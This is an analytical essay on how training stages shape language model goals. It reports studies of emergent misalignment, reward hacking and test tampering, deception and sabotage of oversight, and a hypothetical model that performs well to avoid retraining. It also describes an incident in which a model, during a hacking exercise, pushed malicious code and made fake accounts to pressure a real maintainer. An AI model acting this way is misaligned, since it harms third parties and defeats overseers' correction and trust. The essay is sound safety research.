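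Outsiders usually can't calculate how the leading developers divide their computation between prediction and reward training because, according to the Oxford essay, developers don't usually publish how many tokens each answer takes in reward training. "Mostly prediction" is still a good description of where these models get their information, but it may no longer describe how developers use their computation. It is an even poorer guide to behaviour, because a small amount of information can determine which of its many abilities a model uses.

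### What small changes could mean for values

Pretraining supplies moral concepts as well as mathematical ones. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested four pretrained models on statements such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". Asked directly, the smallest Llama model did only slightly better than chance. The researchers then used an algorithm that looks for true-or-false labels that fit together well according to the model, without using any human answers. For every model, these labels agreed with people's judgements at least 81% of the time, and they did better than fine-tuned chatbots' answers.

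The results were weaker when the models had to compare how pleasant two outcomes were. On these questions, the algorithm raised the smallest Llama model's accuracy from 52% to 60%, compared with 65% to 86% on everyday moral judgements. Some of the everyday cases came from a Reddit forum, so similar discussions may have appeared in the pretraining data. More importantly, the tests measured the models' moral judgement rather than their motivation.

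If a pretrained model already has the concepts, very little reward might be enough to select among them. Picking one character from a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits, and R1-Zero's scores could have carried more than 200,000 times that amount. The small size of the changes is therefore no evidence that a model's values have stayed the same.

Measures of average change could also miss a change in values. Suppose that on 1% of prompts a model can earn a higher score by lying, and that training makes it lie 100 times as often on those prompts, raising the rate from 0.1% to 10%. If nothing else changes, the average divergence from the original model is only about 0.004, compared with 0.45 in the three-answer example.

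## Which goals fine-tuning installs, and how far they generalize

Maths scores can show how much reward changes a model, but not which goals it ends up pursuing. To investigate those goals, researchers fine-tune a model on one narrow kind of behaviour and then test it on something unrelated. How far the behaviour spreads is a clue to what the model learned. Many of these experiments train the model by imitation, which tests whether it can acquire values without reward. Only experiments that train with reward can directly test what sparse reward does.

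### Bad code and bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to imitate answers to 6,000 requests for Python code. The answers included security flaws that the user had not asked for, without mentioning them. The model then misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code, an effect called emergent misalignment. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

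According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training answers contained secure code, or when the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The educational case is especially informative because the model still learned to write insecure code. The persona selection model predicts this difference, since someone who writes insecure code for a class is being helpful, unlike someone who slips it to an unsuspecting customer.

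Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Training GPT-4o to imitate any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

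The researchers then trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with rewards instead of example answers to imitate. A second model scored its answers, rewarding accuracy in some runs and inaccuracy in others. Rewarding inaccuracy also produced misalignment, which grew as training continued. Later versions became incoherent too, so the researchers tested the last version that gave incoherent answers less than 5% of the time.

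The result from training with rewards is more direct evidence about sparse reward, because a score could not convey a bad character in detail the way a set of wrong answers could. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the pretrained model already represents it. However, every answer got a score, so these rewards were not rare.

Reward had a stronger effect on a version of o3-mini without safety training, whereas safety training had made no meaningful difference in imitation training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in reward training because the model learns from its own answers, and a safer model writes fewer bad ones.

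These results are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Byrnes's account, in which imitation should not change values. Training by imitation and training by reward led to similar behaviour on the same questions. A defender could still say that imitation changes only which character the model writes as, while reward changes its values, but would need evidence that the two models differ internally.

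### The character inside the model

To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool that isolated the error-tracking features in Llama. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity while the model processed pretraining text, which gave them 2.1 million features. They then artificially strengthened each of the 1,000 features that became most active after the model was trained on bad advice. Ten of these features controlled misalignment most strongly.

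The strongest of these features activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions made them behave better. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Its activity increased even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, which was too few to produce any misaligned answers on the main test.

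The reward-trained models sometimes named a character in their reasoning. Before training, o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT, but afterwards it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona or called itself "AntiGPT".

The kind of bad character that appeared varied with the narrow fine-tuning data, though. Several of the ten features respond to sarcasm or satire. Training on obviously wrong advice activated some of these more than training on subtly wrong advice did, and the resulting models gave more absurd answers. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

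Wang and colleagues picked out these features from models that were already misaligned, so the features might describe the change without explaining it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting a persona representation before training any misaligned model. It then compares the effects of intervening on that representation and on random ones of the same size. This is better evidence that fine-tuning draws on something pretraining built.

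### How far a trained behaviour spreads

Emergent misalignment seems easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and had it imitate secure code for 35 small training steps. The share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

But the model may still show the bad character in situations that resemble the training that produced it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model could pass the usual tests but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues related to code, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string. Wang and colleagues mostly asked ordinary questions, so they could have missed this.

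Mixing good and bad data had the same effect. When up to 90% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary conversation, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned. With the Python format, the figure reached 25.0%.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish and contained poison, and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. The misalignment had spread from recipes to other advice, but only on topics related to the sea. Shard theory predicts this kind of dependence on context, although Dubiński and colleagues trained the model only by imitation. They suggest that models may learn "conditional personas", which would mean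 that no single character explains a chatbot's behavior in every context.

A habit learned from reward can also spread beyond the context in which it was rewarded. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. A reward meant to encourage that personality also favoured answers that mentioned these creatures. In 76.2% of the training datasets OpenAI checked, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher than answers to the same problems without either word.

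Responses with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But during training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them.

Developers then reused some of the models' own answers as training examples, which helped spread the habit of mentioning creatures to later models. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the two words more often than its predecessor. Its training examples also contained unusual numbers of references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

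This agrees with Byrnes's prediction that reward strengthens whatever predicts the score, intended or not. The other animals might be an example of Millidge's idea that value spreads between neighbouring concepts, unless the reward had favoured them too. OpenAI was investigating released products rather than running a controlled experiment, so it could not completely separate the effects of reward and imitation. Nothing in the account suggests that the models *wanted* to talk about goblins. They did not, for example, steer users towards fantasy stories so that they could mention goblins. Their habit is more like that of the man who turns on every radio he sees.

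### Permission to cheat

Reward hacking is a more serious accident because the model learns to defeat the purpose of the test. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied it by rewarding a model on coding tasks taken from the company's own training. A model that learned to cheat on these tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, including deception and sabotage. When the researchers stated in the training prompts that cheating was allowed, the model still cheated and earned the reward, but the cheating largely stopped spreading to other misconduct.

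Researchers call this inoculation prompting. The behaviour and the reward stayed the same while the resulting values differed, so nobody could have predicted the difference from a record of the model's actions and scores.

The persona selection model explains this with Bayes' rule. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the Assistant starts with a 99% chance of being a rule-follower and a 1% chance of being a cheat. On an ordinary prompt, a rule-follower would exploit a faulty test 1% of the time and a cheat 50% of the time.

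| Times the training rewards cheating | Chance of a cheat, ordinary prompt | Chance of a cheat, cheating allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 34% | 1% |
| 2 | 96% | 1% |

In the last column, a rule-follower given permission also exploits the test 50% of the time. The behaviour is then no evidence about character, so the odds do not change.

The reward-based views can explain the result too. If reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, the model practises getting away with something under one prompt and following instructions under the other. Changing the prompt also changes which connections helped to produce the cheating, and so which ones the policy-gradient rule strengthens. The result does rule out the simpler idea that a model comes to value whatever the scorer measures, regardless of how it understood the task.

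Permission may hide some of the problem rather than prevent it. Dubiński and colleagues used inoculation prompts while training models to imitate data that included insecure code and obvious lies. The models passed the standard tests, but showed misalignment when given the inoculation prompt or innocent prompts with similar wording, even some with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the models imitated answers like their own or when the examples included reasoning. Anthropic's reward training probably had both features, so the remaining risk there may be smaller than in most of these experiments.

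Training a model to cheat does not always cause misalignment as broad as training it on bad advice does. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems, the models gave no misaligned answers on the main test, but they deceived, made things up and sabotaged oversight more often. The toxic persona feature also became more active.

A model may learn to cheat before reward training begins. *Countdown-Code* used number puzzles in which a model could either solve the problem or tamper with the test. Models could learn to tamper by imitating example solutions, even when only 1% of those solutions contained tampering.

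### Honest answers from suspect reasoning

The opposite arrangement keeps every answer honest but changes the reasoning behind it. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and colleagues had a model solve coding problems under instructions that encouraged it to cheat on the tests. They removed the solutions that cheated, deleted the instructions from the prompts, and trained the model to imitate the remaining responses. The model still became more likely to cheat.

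The model seems to have learned from the reasoning in the examples as well as from the final answers, which on their own should have made it more honest. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. An honest programmer who keeps thinking about the tests may later look for ways around them.

However, when one of the researchers sampled ten of the passages, seven looked innocent, one was borderline, and two were as suspicious as the examples in the original post. Some of the effect may therefore come from subtler patterns in the text, not from explicit thoughts about passing tests. The final set also had only 146 examples. The training was by imitation, but shard theory's claim is about thoughts that lead to *reward*, so an experiment that scored only final answers would test it better.

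The same technique can work in the other direction. Azarbal describes a version in which the model writes answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then learns to give those answers under more permissive instructions. Developers can use this to train the model to behave well even without instructions to do so.

### Why a score cannot settle the motive

In ordinary reward training, developers see a model's answers and scores but have little control over why it gives those answers. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, describes an AI as having many learned patterns of thought, each of which affects its behaviour in certain situations, and describes training as giving more influence to the patterns that produce high-scoring behaviour. Training can therefore distinguish between two motives only if they lead to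 different behaviour.

In the earlier example of two models that write equally good programs, one reasoned about the task and the other about the score. A third model might have a different goal, perhaps influence over the future, and get the same score as the other two because it works well to avoid being retrained or replaced.

A flawed scorer gives some of these motives higher scores than others. Suppose that the three start with 90%, 9% and 1% of the influence, and that each round of training multiplies a motive's influence by *e* raised to its average score. On 5% of the tasks, only cheating earns the point. The other two motives lead the system to cheat on those tasks, so they average 1, while the task-focused motive averages 0.95.

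| Motive | Share at the start | Share after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | 90% | 6% |
| Getting a high score | 9% | 85% |
| Some further end | 1% | 9% |

The scorer's flaw has nearly eliminated the task-focused motive, as we would expect from Byrnes's account of drift. But the ratio of the other two is still 9 to 1, because they always received the same scores. That ratio depends on what the model was like before fine-tuning, as it did for the two correct answers in the previous section's selection formula. A perfect scorer would have left all three shares unchanged.

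The difference could matter a great deal after training. In the comments on the essay, one of its two writers argues that a model seeking high scores would probably behave in use much as it did in training, while one that performed well only to serve its own ends would be far more likely to try to take control.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection. A system that thinks about its own motives might change them in ways that training never selected for. Tests of behaviour, like scores, can fail to reveal a system's motives. *From personas to intentions* warns that training could improve a system's results on safety tests without changing its underlying motives.

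The experiments on bad code and permission to cheat suggest that when several goals fit the training equally well, the model's existing associations and the context of training mostly determine which one it learns. The experiments provide less evidence about the third motive, since a model that openly praises Nazis is not hiding an aim to protect its record.

### Which stage sets a model's values

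If earlier training breaks the ties, it matters when a model acquires its leanings. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked Llama and Qwen models through fine-tuning. The models answered 550 questions about 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Fine-tuning quickly changed the opinions that small Llama models expressed, even though the training examples weren't meant to teach opinions. When a model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, the probability of a supportive answer rose instead, by 0.15. The models were copying the slant of the examples. About 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral,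 and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, using three methods. Proximal policy optimization trains a scorer on the pairs, then uses its scores as the reward for training the model. The other two methods directly adjust the probabilities of the better and worse answers. In addition to a standard set of pairs, the researchers made one in which the better answer always supported a position and the worse one opposed it.

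| Method | Change in support for immigration, standard pairs | Change with pairs that differ in stance |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimization | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Direct preference optimization | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| Simple preference optimization | +0.18 | +0.15 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that imitation sets a model's values and that later training on ordinary preferences barely changes them, because the better and worse answers usually differ in style rather than stance. This conclusion seems too strong, since training on standard pairs sometimes changes values about as much as training on Alpaca does, and support for action on climate change rose by up to 0.27. But the large shift under direct preference optimization shows that the content of the pairs matters.

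Only proximal policy optimization is reward training in the usual sense, and it failed to shift the model even when the pairs differed in stance. This is partly because it penalizes moving away from the starting model, and the researchers found larger changes when they weakened that penalty. The result also concerns opinions rather than goals, since a model can lean towards supporting immigration without doing anything to bring it about.

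In Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), researchers gave a pretrained Gemini model only the imitation stage of its fine-tuning. To their surprise, most of Gemini's safety properties seemed to come from pretraining and imitation together, not from reward training. They do not claim that this holds for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

Removing examples of an unwanted trait from the imitation stage often fails to remove the trait. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines three such traits in Gemini: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning selects a character, and the remaining examples still imply the same one.

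Adding a trait is easier. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash first on documents that described Gemini as having certain traits, then on example conversations that displayed them. The conversations instilled the traits well enough that Gemini showed them in unfamiliar situations. Gemini acquired the traits without any reward, as the persona selection model predicts.

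### Changing what a model reads first

The persona selection model also implies that pretraining text affects which characters are available. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other.

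The researchers then described situations to each pretrained model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and offered it two actions, one of them bad. The bad action might, for example, help an AI avoid a shutdown or gain resources. Some of the situations came from the artificial documents, and others were new.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations in the documents | Bad choices, new situations |
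|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to new situations. The bad examples had an effect only in situations like those they described.

A pretrained model that chooses the bad option may only be predicting what an AI assistant would choose, which need not reflect the model's own goals. The results after fine-tuning therefore matter more. Tice and colleagues gave every version of the model the same imitation training, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on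 ordinary text. Adding these documents only at the end of pretraining, as half of an extra 1 billion tokens, still produced most of the benefit.

After fine-tuning, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. This result does not fit a simple account in which models adopt the behaviour described in their training data. The extra documents may have helped the model recognize bad behaviour more clearly, which would have made that behaviour easier for fine-tuning to suppress.

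Tice and colleagues describe the models as fulfilling expectations about AI that they learned in pretraining. This resembles active inference, but a model that selects a character from its pretraining text would behave the same way, so the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations. It also left out the reward training on checked answers that leading developers use, and the models only chose between two options. The good documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment, so later training that points to a worse character can apparently still override a better starting one.

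### Knowing that an attack would do harm

None of these tests involved a capable model pursuing a difficult task for hours. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had turned on internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

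Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation. They stopped the record just before the model submitted the code and edited the summary of its work so far, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In some replays the model continued the task, and in others they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

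With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. Yet with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every replay. Five of the other six models also frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question, and the gap was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

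The test for a goal, as described at the start, is to change what the model believes. If Mythos 5 had been trying to avoid harm during the task, learning that the maintainer was real should have stopped it from attacking. An explicit instruction had much more effect than the facts did. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 replays.

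The model may not have connected the facts with what it was doing, which could explain part of the gap even if its motives were the same. Across the models, only 11–57% of the replays that ended in an attack included any reasoning about real-world harm. This resembles the experiment in which Qwen models could identify a liar but still trusted the liar's report.

But the mistakes favoured one conclusion. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated, for example because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though a real programmer who uses such an assistant would have that file too. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning. After analysing some of its own incidents, Anthropic similarly described biased reasoning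 and a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task.

The replays were simulations, so a model that suspected this was right, even if its arguments were bad. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it suspected a simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5, the only model without a clear gap, may have held back partly because it more often suspected that it was in an alignment test.

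Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may generalize better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Heavy reward for finishing such tasks could produce that pattern, and so could a character that depends on context, like the one that appeared only near fish. To find out which, researchers would need to compare the model before and after its reward training.
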